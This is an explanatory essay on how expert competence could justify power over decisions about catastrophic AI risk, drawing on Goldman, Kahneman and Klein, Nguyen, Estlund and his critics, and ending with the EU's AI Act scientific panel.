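# Tests of competence for deciding about unprecedented AI risks

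## Who should decide about a danger without precedent

Some researchers believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, but people who work on AI still estimate its probability, often called "p(doom)", and their estimates range from almost zero to almost 100 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a figure below 0.01 percent in 2024 and called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.9 percent or more over the next hundred years. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said about 20 percent in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said 25 percent in 2025. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand in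 probability and about ten million in odds (1 to 9,999 against 999 to 1).

Some of this comes from wording. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within this century, but people who quote a figure often mean something wider, or assume that very capable AI arrives first. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, put the probability of human extinction as a result of building powerful AI at about 20 percent, and the probability that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building it at about 50 percent. Wording can therefore account for a factor of two or three, but it is hard to see how it could account for a factor of ten thousand.

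The disagreement matters because somebody has to decide what to do despite it. Suppose a company plans a training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model) far larger than any before it. An official would allow it if they believed LeCun's figure and forbid it if they believed Yampolskiy's.

A common answer is that those who know most should decide. Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, collects the arguments for this: science settles questions by testing, not by majority vote; popular accounts exaggerate both the dangers and the promise of AI; and the technology changes faster than democratic bodies can deliberate. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when she thinks epidemiologists' knowledge had to override public opinion on lockdowns. She also gives the arguments against, that AI affects everybody and that technical specialists overlook ethical and social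 effects, and ends up favouring a mixture of expert and democratic decision-making. The pandemic is a weaker model for AI than it looks, because epidemiologists had earlier epidemics to learn from and could watch infections rise or fall within weeks. In most democracies, they also only advised elected governments, which made the decisions.

Epistocracy is political philosophers' term for a system that gives more political power to people who count as knowing more. Any epistocracy needs a competence criterion, a rule or test for who qualifies, such as a degree, a score or an exam.

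### What passing a test might confer

"Deciding" covers several kinds of power, and a test of competence could confer any of them.

- A voice: the right to speak and put evidence before the people who decide.
- An advisory seat: a standing place on a body that the deciders must consult and may overrule.
- A veto: the power to stop something, without the power to order it.
- A vote: a share in the decision itself.

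Whether a training run goes ahead can depend on how much power the experts have. Suppose five experts put the risk from a run at 0.01, 2, 5, 20 and 99 percent, and each would stop any run with a risk above 10 percent. If each holds a veto, the run stops, and the expert who said 99 percent could stop it alone, whatever the other four estimated. If they decide by majority vote, the run goes ahead by three to two. If they only advise, a minister hears all five estimates and decides.

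The harm a bad test can do depends on the power it grants. A badly mistaken person with a veto can block a useful technology for everybody, while one badly mistaken voter among many usually changes nothing. Only tests that grant a vote or a veto amount to epistocracy in the strict sense, because a voice or an advisory seat takes no authority away from anyone else. The line is blurry in practice, since an adviser whom a minister never dares to contradict has something close to a veto.

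### What the decision requires

A good decision about the training run would take more than knowledge of AI. Somebody has to understand how models train, what they can do, and which safeguards hold. Somebody has to use that understanding to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred, which is a different skill. The decision also depends on how much risk is worth running, and for whose benefit.

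Growiec and Prettner's own model shows how much the answer can depend on values once the probabilities are set. In it, a benevolent planner decides how much extinction risk humanity should accept in return for faster economic growth from transformative AI, defined as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. With a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner pays large sums to reduce the risk and may prefer not to build the technology if the risk cannot be eliminated. If instead the value of extra wealth has no upper limit, the expected gain from abundance can outweigh the loss from extinction. The decision therefore depends partly on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich, which a computer science degree does not teach.

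The people in charge also need good will, meaning that they must want to use their power for everyone and must report honestly what they believe. A test can measure some of these competences and miss the others. Someone can score very well on technical questions and still have poor judgment about rare events, or own a large stake in the company that wants to start the run.

### How a layperson finds an expert

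In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how people can reasonably choose between experts, such as doctors or mechanics, whose work they can't check. His novice hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion in the field that he trusts enough to decide between them. Goldman calls someone an expert in the strong sense if they have an unusually large stock of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can apply them to new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it, but may be largely wrong about the answers. LeCun and Yampolskiy both plausibly have weak expertise in the AI debate. They cannot both be experts on AI catastrophe in the strong sense, and a useful test would have to distinguish between them.

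Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and the rivals' track records.

Arguments give a novice limited help in choosing between experts. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice whether one side answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered. That is some evidence of who knows more, though a polished speaker can give the same impression without the knowledge. The dispute over AI offers little evidence even of this kind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and generalists with strong forecasting records discussed threats to humanity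 for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group materially changed the other's views. A citizen who watches an evening's debate is unlikely to find a decisive argument that both groups missed.

Counting heads seems safer, and Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why it often is not. Let H be some claim and X an expert who believes it. X's belief supports H to the extent that this ratio is greater than one:

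P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)

When another expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is one and it adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often for true claims and false ones. Two experts who worked independently, each with a ratio of 2, together multiply the odds of H by 4, whereas one such expert and ten people who merely echo that expert multiply the odds by only 2.

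It is unclear how independent the estimates of AI risk are, and at least one well-known estimate is openly not independent. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, put the risk at more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent all things considered. The lower estimate takes other people's opinions into account, so a novice who counts it alongside theirs counts some opinions twice. The experts also disagree, and Goldman warns that when experts are split, a small group of reliable and independent judges can outweigh a larger one.

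Credentials are an indirect form of agreement among experts. On Goldman's account, a degree certifies that established experts found its holder competent in their methods and basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that its holder can build working systems, because anyone can see that the systems work. It is evidence that the holder can judge catastrophic risks only if the examiners knew something about catastrophe.

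Bias is easier for an outsider to spot than good judgment. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This kind of evidence applies fairly easily to AI, because a chief executive who will profit from a training run is in roughly the same position as the drug companies. But it only gives a reason to discount some people's views. It does not show which of the others judge well, and a bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a novice to see.

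The remaining test is an expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people cannot tell today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens and credit whoever predicted it. Predictions of AI catastrophe may be confirmed too late, since a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to check them. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence as well. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 10 percent and another at 50 percent, and the century ends without one, the result favours the more optimistic expert by 0.9 to 0.5, which is less than two to one after more than seventy years. A correct eclipse forecast is much stronger evidence because it could have been wrong in so many ways. Goldman makes the same point about a doctor who picks the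 right medicine out of tens of thousands.

One can still judge people by their record on other questions, such as short-range forecasts about AI, and hope that the skill carries over. However, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Short-range questions may therefore fail to separate the people whose long-range views are furthest apart.

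### Skill without feedback

Whether skill carries over depends on how people acquire it. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues about what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many infants. Stock pickers have no comparable signs to learn, since the price would already reflect them.

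Kahneman and Klein group long-range political forecasting with stock picking, as activities in which there is, to a good approximation, nothing reliable to learn. They rely on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Forecasting an AI catastrophe looks like a hard case of the same kind, because the forecast is long-range, it depends on politics as well as engineering, and the forecaster has never seen such a catastrophe.

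Kahneman and Klein also describe fractionated expertise, which is real skill in some of a profession's tasks but not in others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters do better with rain than with hail. AI researchers probably fit the pattern, because they learn quickly whether a model trains properly but get no such feedback on whether it will one day escape human control. Kahneman and Klein conclude that how sure a person feels is an unreliable guide to whether that person is right, so confidence doesn't help identify where someone's skill ends.

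Their conditions concern intuition, but they are still relevant to people who estimate AI risk from explicit premises. Those arguments mostly consist of considerations that don't add up to a number, so a person has to judge how much weight each deserves. A formula can replace that kind of judgment in deciding on personal loans, but not here, because building one requires a body of similar cases and an outcome to measure.

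The better hope is that smaller failures of AI systems will give experts the feedback they lack. Growiec and Prettner argue that this won't happen with the most advanced systems, because people can no longer correct an AI once it has taken control of critical decisions. On their view, the attempt to give it acceptable goals has to succeed the first time it matters. If they are wrong, and dangerous systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, experts could start to build a track record.

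### No outside check

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) classifies fields by how well laypeople can identify the experts. In obvious fields, ordinary adults can see whether the work succeeds. Planes rarely crash, so it is reasonable to trust aeronautical engineering as a whole, and therefore the licences the profession issues. In subtle fields, only an insider can tell good work from bad. Laypeople can still have reason to trust a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Most people cannot assess particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors run. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such a link a cognitive island, where one must already be an expert to recognise another. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

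Nguyen does not discuss AI, but on his terms building AI systems is an obvious field and estimating the chance of catastrophe is a subtle one. A working reactor is evidence for the physics because the reactor depends on the physics being right. A working chatbot does not depend on anybody's estimate of catastrophe being right, so its success is no evidence for its builders' estimates. There may be partial links between the two fields, for example through research that tests models for dangerous behaviour. Nguyen calls subtle fields with only partial links to obvious ones "cognitive swamps", which is probably a fairer description here than "islands".

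Nguyen thinks outsiders can sometimes use experts in such fields. Someone with partial knowledge can find a better judge than themselves, for instance an adviser whose new arguments repeatedly prove, on reflection, better than their own. But a person who starts with poor judgment may pick poor advisers, who then confirm the error. And even when this method works for one person, it does not produce what Nguyen calls a public license, a way of evaluating experts that all parties to a dispute accept. He expects libertarians and progressives to trust different economists even where they agree on who is an economist. Likewise, citizens who already fear AI and those who already think the fear is silly will choose different experts, and both can do so in good faith.

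### Two questions for every test

A competence criterion for decisions about AI catastrophe has to meet two conditions. It must be valid, meaning that it picks out people who judge this particular risk better than others do, and every reasonable citizen must be able to accept being ruled by its result. The philosopher David Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement is a version of the second condition. It holds that power over others needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view.

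A test might identify the best judges and still be open to reasonable objection from people who distrust whoever wrote the questions. A lottery avoids that objection but does not select for expertise. The standard a selection method must meet also depends on how much power it confers. A criterion that half the country rejects may be adequate for choosing witnesses at a public hearing, but it is a much worse basis for choosing who decides whether a training run goes ahead.

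## Estlund's objection to ranking citizens by competence

Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" and also made the best-known argument against it. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, first sets out the case for rule by the knowledgeable as three claims:

1. Political decisions can be better or worse by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached the decision.
2. A relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
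3. Their better knowledge justifies their having political authority over others.

The first claim implies that allowing a proposed training run is either a good or a bad decision, however anyone votes. The second implies that some people are better than others at telling which it is. The third implies that those people should decide.

Some democrats attack the first claim. They argue that a political decision can only be good by coming from a fair vote, so there is nothing for experts to know. Estlund rejects this view because it implies that people who campaign for civil rights laws are deeply confused about their own cause, since they believe such laws are just before anyone votes on them. The first claim is also harder to attack for AI than for much of politics, because whether a system escapes human control is a question of fact that no vote can change.

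Estlund also grants the second claim, that some people judge better than others, because it is modest. It can be true even if everyone is fallible, people disagree about who the better judges are, and everyone deserves equal respect. The spread in estimates of AI risk supports it, since LeCun and Yampolskiy cannot both be judging the danger well.

Estlund also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the people who know best would do what they think is best for everyone. His objection therefore applies even to honest experts, and an expert's financial stake in the outcome would be a further problem.

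### From expert to boss

Estlund objects to the third claim. He calls the step from "she knows better" to "she may rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to people who take it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and a patient may refuse the best surgeon in the country. Medicine is therefore not a clear counterexample to Estlund's objection, even though nobody would put a question of surgery to a vote. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so a government needs some other basis for its power.

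Estlund's main example is religious. Suppose one religion is true and its teachings settle how a country should be run. If knowledge alone gave people the right to rule, that religion's believers would be entitled to rule everyone who sincerely believes something else. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knows God's will, it does not follow that the state may force atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. The atheists would still have a legitimate complaint, because the case for coercing them depends on a claim they reasonably reject.

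### What the requirement says

This complaint rests on the qualified acceptability requirement. Under this requirement, one person has authority or legitimate coercive power over another only if that power has a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. For Estlund, power is legitimate if the state is morally permitted to enforce a command because of the process that produced it, and it has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey. He applies the full requirement to legitimacy and only a weaker counterpart to authority.

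In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund argues that people can have a duty to obey an arrangement they never agreed to if refusing to agree would have been wrong. He gives the example of a society that has no criminal courts until somebody devises jury trials. Refusing to accept the juries' authority would be wrong, partly because all qualified points of view can agree that jury trials are fairly good at reaching the right verdict. People would have a duty to obey experts on AI catastrophe only if all qualified points of view could likewise agree that the experts were reliable.

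Estlund's acceptability requirement is a necessary condition, so a law can meet it and still be illegitimate for other reasons. A justification fails if any possible qualified point of view would reject it, even if that view is false and no living person holds it. The losers of a vote may think a new tax unjust, and may be right, but the law can still be legitimate if all qualified points of view could accept the procedure that produced it.

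Estlund holds that a false belief can defeat a justification built on true ones, which may seem odd. He argues that if it is true that people may coerce each other only on grounds that reasonable but mistaken people could accept, then anyone who cares about the truth has to accept that.

Estlund gives no general definition of "qualified". He prefers the word to "reasonable", which the philosopher John Rawls used in a similar principle, because "reasonable" has associations from ordinary speech. Some views are clearly disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others. If such views counted, a Nazi could defeat any sensible law by objecting to it. Many mistaken views remain qualified. Estlund doesn't discuss AI, but someone who thinks the danger negligible and someone who thinks catastrophe almost certain both seem to hold qualified views. Someone who would be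 glad to see machines kill everyone probably does not.

### Why equal votes need less defence

A competence criterion for political power ranks some citizens above others as rulers. Estlund calls such a ranking an invidious comparison and argues that no invidious comparison can meet the requirement. An obvious rejoinder is that reasonable people can also doubt that majority rule produces good decisions, so equal voting may fail the requirement as well.

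Estlund argues that unequal voting adds a relation of ruler and ruled that equal voting lacks. Under majority rule, the losers of a vote are subject to the winners on that decision, but everyone has the same formal standing in the next one. If some people have more votes than others, or some have none, those with fewer or no votes are formally and permanently subject to the rest. This extra relation needs its own justification, and if no acceptable one exists, the default is equal suffrage. Estlund derives this default from the requirement of acceptable justification, so he does not have to assume that democracy is good.

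Yuval Eylon objected that a stable majority can dominate a minority just as thoroughly as a privileged class can. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that majority rule gives nobody a special status. A majority is just the people who happened to vote the same way, so a citizen on the losing side cannot ask, "why them and not me?" Each citizen excluded under an epistocracy can ask this, and the answer must be one that cannot be denied from any qualified point of view.

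Majority rule still has to meet the requirement in its own right. Estlund argues that fairness alone would not justify it, because tossing a coin is equally fair. He thinks all qualified points of view can accept that public discussion followed by voting does better than a coin. He allows that some group might make more accurate decisions, and claims only that democracy is the most accurate of the procedures that everyone qualified could accept. On this view, a society might have to accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe from AI in order to use a procedure that it can justify to everyone.

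### A licensing panel for AI

Suppose a government proposes that no company may start a large training run without approval from a panel of seven scientists. If the panel approves a run, everyone else has to live with the result. A citizen who has read a good deal about AI accepts Estlund's first two claims, that a run is either too dangerous or not and that some people can judge this better than she can. She still asks why these seven should decide.

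The government may answer that the seven understand how AI systems work. She can accept this and still doubt that such knowledge lets anyone estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The government may add that other researchers regard the seven as leaders in their field. But those researchers disagree about the danger, so whoever is on the list, some eminent scientist will think that several of them are badly wrong about it. LeCun would presumably think so of a panel of worried researchers, and Yampolskiy of a panel of unworried ones. It is hard to call her doubt crazy or vicious when leading researchers share it, and under the requirement she doesn't have to show that the list is wrong.

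Mixing the two camps does not solve the problem, because somebody has to choose the proportions. In the earlier example, two of the five experts thought the run too risky to allow. If three of the five sit on a panel and decide by majority, there are ten possible panels. The three that include both worried experts would stop the run and the other seven would allow it, so whoever picks the panel largely makes the decision. The government could try to match the balance of opinion among experts, but it would first have to decide who counts as an expert.

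The citizen could object even if all seven agreed on the probability, because they would still have to decide how much risk is worth running.

Other kinds of expert power are much less open to this objection. Inspectors who can ground an airliner rely on engineering that anyone can see working, so a citizen would have little basis for insisting that they know no more about wings than she does. The two conditions on a competence criterion are therefore connected, because few reasonable objections would remain to a test whose validity was evident to everybody. Estlund would still not accept such a test as a basis for extra votes, because he thinks people can reasonably suspect that a group chosen for its knowledge has some hidden bias that outweighs it. But the citizen who objects to the AI panel does not need to suspect a hidden bias, because the experts disagree in public.

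### Advice, vetoes and delegated power

The requirement concerns authority and coercive power, so it does not apply to advice. The objection would apply in full if the law obliged ministers to follow a panel's advice. It applies less clearly to advisers whom ministers never dare to contradict, because Estlund's argument is about formal power.

A veto over training runs is formal power. Its holder uses the law to stop a company from doing what it wants, and also decides for all the citizens who hoped to benefit. For AI, it is doubtful that a power to prevent things needs less justification than a power to order them, because people who expect great benefits from a new system will see a veto as a heavy imposition, and people who fear the system will feel the same about a panel's refusal to veto it.

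Democracies give judges, central bankers and safety regulators powers that other citizens lack, partly because of what they know. Estlund writes that he is not sure he wants to reject the greater voting power of elected legislators, appointed officials and judges. He objects to the narrower idea that some citizens should have extra power because they are wiser. An appointed regulator can instead trace their power to an elected government that everyone had an equal vote in choosing.

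This suggests that a legislature could set up the seven-member panel and choose its members for their expertise, provided that it could later dismiss them or abolish the panel. If it handed over its power for good, everyone else would be permanently subject to the seven, which is the relation Estlund objects to. He doesn't draw this line himself, and people could reasonably disagree about how easy dismissal would have to be. A panel that ministers can dismiss the day after an unwelcome decision is not very different from an advisory body.

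### Does equal voting pass the same test?

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that the requirement does not rule out some kinds of epistocracy, including giving some citizens extra votes. He thinks Estlund makes the opposing view look more despotic than it is. People might have extra votes only on subjects they know about, so that teachers had more say on schools and judges on criminal law. Everyone could then be an expert on some issues and a layperson on others. Most people already accept an inequality of this sort between adults and children.

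Extra votes for AI researchers on questions about AI would be an epistocracy of this mild kind. Estlund has the beginnings of a reply, because he allows that giving factions extra votes in rotation might make no invidious comparison. Excluding children is similar, since everyone starts life as a child and most people grow up. Extra votes for expertise on different subjects might also balance out if the subjects were of similar importance. But a teacher's extra say on schools would hardly make up for having less say about a danger to her life.

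Lippert-Rasmussen's second argument answers Estlund's objection to John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher who proposed extra votes for educated people. Estlund objects that the educated may have a hidden bias. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that nobody can reasonably reject one option on a ground that applies just as well to the only alternative. Votes have to be either equal or unequal, and the public may have a hidden bias too. Majorities have sometimes been more prejudiced than the educated minority. If the suspicion of bias is a sufficient reason to reject unequal votes, it is also a sufficient reason to reject equal votes. Thomas Mulligan makes a similar argument in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015). Public reason views, such as Rawls's and Estlund's, require political power to have a justification that reasonable people can accept. Mulligan argues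 that objections of Estlund's kind would be fatal to democracy as well as to epistocracy.

Estlund concedes that people may be able to doubt the wisdom of equal voting on similar grounds, and says he isn't trying to prove that it is the wisest arrangement. But unequal voting puts some people under others, so it needs more justification. The citizen who objects to the AI panel should therefore not rely on a vague suspicion that scientists are biased, since she would have to admit that the public may be biased too. Her stronger objection is that the panel's members claim power over her based on a competence that other experts deny they have, while the public makes no such claim.

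Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that informed citizens would have no qualified objection left if psychological surveys showed that an educated minority was much less biased than the rest. This seems right in principle, or at least it is hard to see how Estlund could still call the objection reasonable if the evidence were very strong. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that some people are better at judging the risk of catastrophe. If any of the proposed tests could provide it, the case for giving those people power would be much stronger.

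Estlund's own reason for resisting epistocracy is more practical. The people who know most might choose the best available policy but have worse options to choose from, because others may comply less willingly with decisions they had no part in. For example, companies and governments might evade a strict worldwide limit on training runs ordered by experts but comply with a looser one adopted by elected legislatures. This is an empirical question, and the opposite could happen if the public trusted scientists more than politicians.

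### A right not to be ruled incompetently

Jason Brennan applies the question about bosses to voters in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He points out that in a democracy with n voters, each formally holds 1/n of the power over everyone else, and he asks who made each of them 1/n of his boss.

His case rests on what he calls the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their life prospects significantly, as a result of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same applies when a generally competent body makes the particular decision incompetently or unreasonably.

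Brennan argues for the principle with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway, the second convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He thinks it would be wrong to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant were guilty. A jury's good record in other trials would make no difference, since the defendant is complaining about this one. Brennan sees no relevant difference between these juries and an electorate in which most voters are ignorant, irrational or prejudiced, because governments also impose momentous decisions by force. He concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters, and that only sufficiently competent people should be allowed to vote.

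Brennan accepts that restricting the vote seems to violate the qualified acceptability requirement, since it distributes power in a way that people can reasonably object to. He thinks universal suffrage is also unjust, because it violates the competence principle. He considers restricted suffrage the lesser injustice and thinks it would probably have better results, although he admits that nobody knows for sure.

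In his later book *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan stresses that his principle is "antiauthority". It takes power away from the incompetent without implying that the competent have a right to it. If so, he doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, since he never argues that knowing more entitles anyone to be boss.

This avoids the wording of Estlund's objection more than its substance. If some citizens lose the vote, the remaining voters rule them, and the state has to decide who loses it by some criterion that the excluded can dispute. Juries are also a doubtful model for excluding voters. A court may dismiss a juror who shows bias, or overturn a verdict when it emerges that the jurors ignored the evidence, but it does not test the whole population beforehand to decide who is fit to serve. The analogy better supports rules about how people with power must behave, such as requiring them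 to hear the evidence on both sides and disclose their financial interests.

The competence principle also applies to experts. Brennan imagines a physician who consults a witchdoctor, who throws alphabet soup into burning fat and reads the name of a drug in the letters. The physician wrongs the patient by prescribing the drug, even if it is the right one, because the method is so unreliable. Expert estimates of AI risk are better informed than that. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgment suggest that nobody has yet had the chance to become reliable at making them, so a panel that treated its own estimates as settled fact could also violate the principle. Since somebody has to decide, the principle favours an expert panel only if there is reason to think it more reliable than an elected government with good advisers, which is a question of validity that the principle does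 not settle.

### Does the requirement meet its own standard?

The qualified acceptability requirement is part of Estlund's justification of political power, so the requirement itself, including its account of who is qualified, has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. If "qualified" meant "red-haired", many redheads would think it absurd that only redheads' objections count, so the requirement would rule itself out. To avoid this, the qualified group has to be what Estlund calls insular, meaning that each member recognises the right of all the members, and only the members, to reject a justification. A closed religious sect might also be insular, so Estlund concludes that insularity is not enough and that the requirement also has to be true. He ensures that qualified people accept it by counting anyone who rejects the correct account of who is qualified as unqualified.

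Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, objects that this solves the problem by definition. A numerical version of his argument shows why he thinks real agreement is unlikely. Suppose that views lie on a scale from 0 to 10 and that those from 3 to 7 are qualified. People at 3 must then recognise people at 7, four steps away, as reasonable, but refuse to recognise people at 2, one step away. But most people find views close to their own easier to respect. Lister says that if Estlund stipulates that everyone qualified accepts the right boundaries, Estlund's principle is to that extent dogmatic, which Estlund wanted to avoid.

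Lister considers several ways to repair Estlund's view. Estlund could drop the demand for shared reasons and require only that a law be acceptable to every qualified point of view, each for its own reasons. An AI panel might pass this test if people who fear AI and people who fear overregulation each expected it to restrain the other side. Or he could apply the requirement to reasons for using political power but not to reasons against using it. People could then block a safety law for reasons that others had no cause to accept, such as a religious belief that God will not let humanity perish.

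The repair that Lister finds most plausible, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, requires only that a law have a plausible defence based on deeper values that nobody can reasonably reject. This would allow much ordinary legislation that Estlund's strict standard may block, such as redistribution, since reasonable people disagree about taxes. But it would also allow epistocracy, because everyone values avoiding mass death, and giving power to the people who know most about the danger has a plausible defence in terms of that value. Estlund's objection therefore depends on the demanding version of the requirement, which has the most trouble meeting its own standard.

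Lister raises another difficulty that is especially awkward for AI. When no option is acceptable to everyone qualified, the state is supposed to refrain from using power, but people can disagree about which option counts as refraining. In his example, a state that forbids assault in public adds a law against domestic assault. The new law restricts violent spouses, but it also means that the state no longer treats someone who defends the victim as an attacker, so it is unclear whether the state is using more power than before. Similarly, a government that forbids a training run coerces the company, but a government that allows it will send the police to protect the company's data centre from people who believe the run may kill them. Whether permission counts as leaving people alone depends on whether one sees the run as private business or as a danger that the company imposes on others. Requiring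 that power be acceptable to everyone qualified may rule out a panel that claims power because of its members' wisdom, but it doesn't settle what should happen to the run in the meantime.

This problem is less serious for the argument about voting, because it is fairly clear which voting system singles nobody out, even if we can't tell which AI policy leaves everybody alone.

### Toleration and emergencies

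David Enoch complains that Estlund gives little positive argument for the requirement and that his decisions about which views are qualified are ad hoc. Estlund admits that he offers little beyond an extension of religious toleration. If it is wrong to coerce people on the basis of a religion they reasonably reject, it should be wrong to coerce them on other grounds they reasonably reject. He adds that answering objections to a principle also supports it. To the charge of being ad hoc, he replies that people can judge particular cases without a general theory. Enoch himself thinks it would be bad to subject atheists to Catholic doctrine, and he doesn't need a complete theory of the good to say so.

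The missing theory matters little for the dispute about expertise, because any sensible account would count both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views as qualified. It matters more for disputes about values. Someone might accept a considerable risk of human extinction for a chance of enormous wealth, a position that Growiec and Prettner's model can produce on some assumptions about the value of wealth. It is not obvious whether a ban on training runs must be justifiable to this person, and Estlund gives no rule for deciding.

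Enoch also thinks democracy should be judged by its consequences, and would drop the requirement altogether. The possibility of catastrophe makes his view more attractive. If some people really knew that a training run would kill everyone, it is hard to believe that reasonable doubts about their credentials should prevent them from stopping it. Estlund leaves room for this, since he says that his theory is about when the state may permissibly enforce its commands, and that under certain conditions people should perhaps want a system that is not legitimate in his sense.

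However, anyone who appeals to an emergency assumes the knowledge that is in dispute. Someone who puts the risk at 99 percent will see an emergency in every large training run, while someone who puts it at 0.01 percent may see one in a ban that delays new medicines for millions of patients. Both could claim an exception from the normal rules, and other people would need some way to tell which of them to trust.

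### What expertise can still justify

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects epistocracy without relying on the requirement. He thinks the best argument for a duty to obey an expert is that the expert judges more reliably than other people do, so obeying would help them to do what they already have reason to do. But obeying helps them only if they can identify the expert reliably enough.

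Suppose a citizen is right 60 percent of the time on her own judgment, a real expert is right 80 percent of the time, and a plausible impostor is right 40 percent of the time. If she picks the real expert with probability q, following her choice makes her right with probability 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), which exceeds 0.6 only if q exceeds one half. If she can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, she gains nothing by obeying. Viehoff argues that in a society with many different outlooks, either citizens have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or different citizens have reason to obey different ones. In either case, nobody has the general authority that a ruler needs. The AI dispute seems to fit this description, since Goldman's novice has little to go on in choosing between the rival experts.

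Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey someone because she is an expert from the claim that a position of authority should go to an expert. In the second case, people must obey whoever holds the position, for some independent reason such as the need to coordinate, and expertise matters only to who gets the job. He thinks experts have no right to such positions, but voters may still choose representatives for their expertise, and people who design institutions may take it into account.

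Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (2020) that well-designed elections already select unusually competent people to make policy. On their view, representative democracy is a kind of epistocracy that avoids the usual objections. Voters judge candidates by their own standards and their votes count equally, so the state does not declare who is competent. A citizen who thinks the winner is incompetent has no official ranking to object to, and can vote against the winner next time.

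Elections therefore do well on acceptability. Their validity for decisions about AI catastrophe is much less certain. Voters choose politicians on many issues besides AI, and they cannot easily check who judges this danger well. Elections also give poor feedback on rare disasters, because a politician who prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to, while one who blocks a popular technology will hear complaints at once. An elected minister who wants to take expert advice still has to decide which experts to believe when they disagree.

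## The AI expert panels of the EU and the UN

In 2026, the European Union and the United Nations each appointed a panel of experts to advise on AI, and Yoshua Bengio sits on both. Neither panel can license training runs, but the EU and the UN still had to decide who counts as an expert, and both relied heavily on credentials.

### Sixty experts for the AI Act

The EU's panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It deals mostly with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the rules on these models.

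The Act sets three conditions for members (*Article 68*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every provider (a company or other body that develops AI systems or models and brings them to market), and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". The Commission must also ensure fair representation of genders and countries.

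The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) turns these conditions into detailed rules. Expertise in the effects of AI counts too, including its effects on fundamental rights. The panel can have at most 60 members. Each EU country, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein gets one to three members if suitable people apply. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must choose the one from the underrepresented gender.

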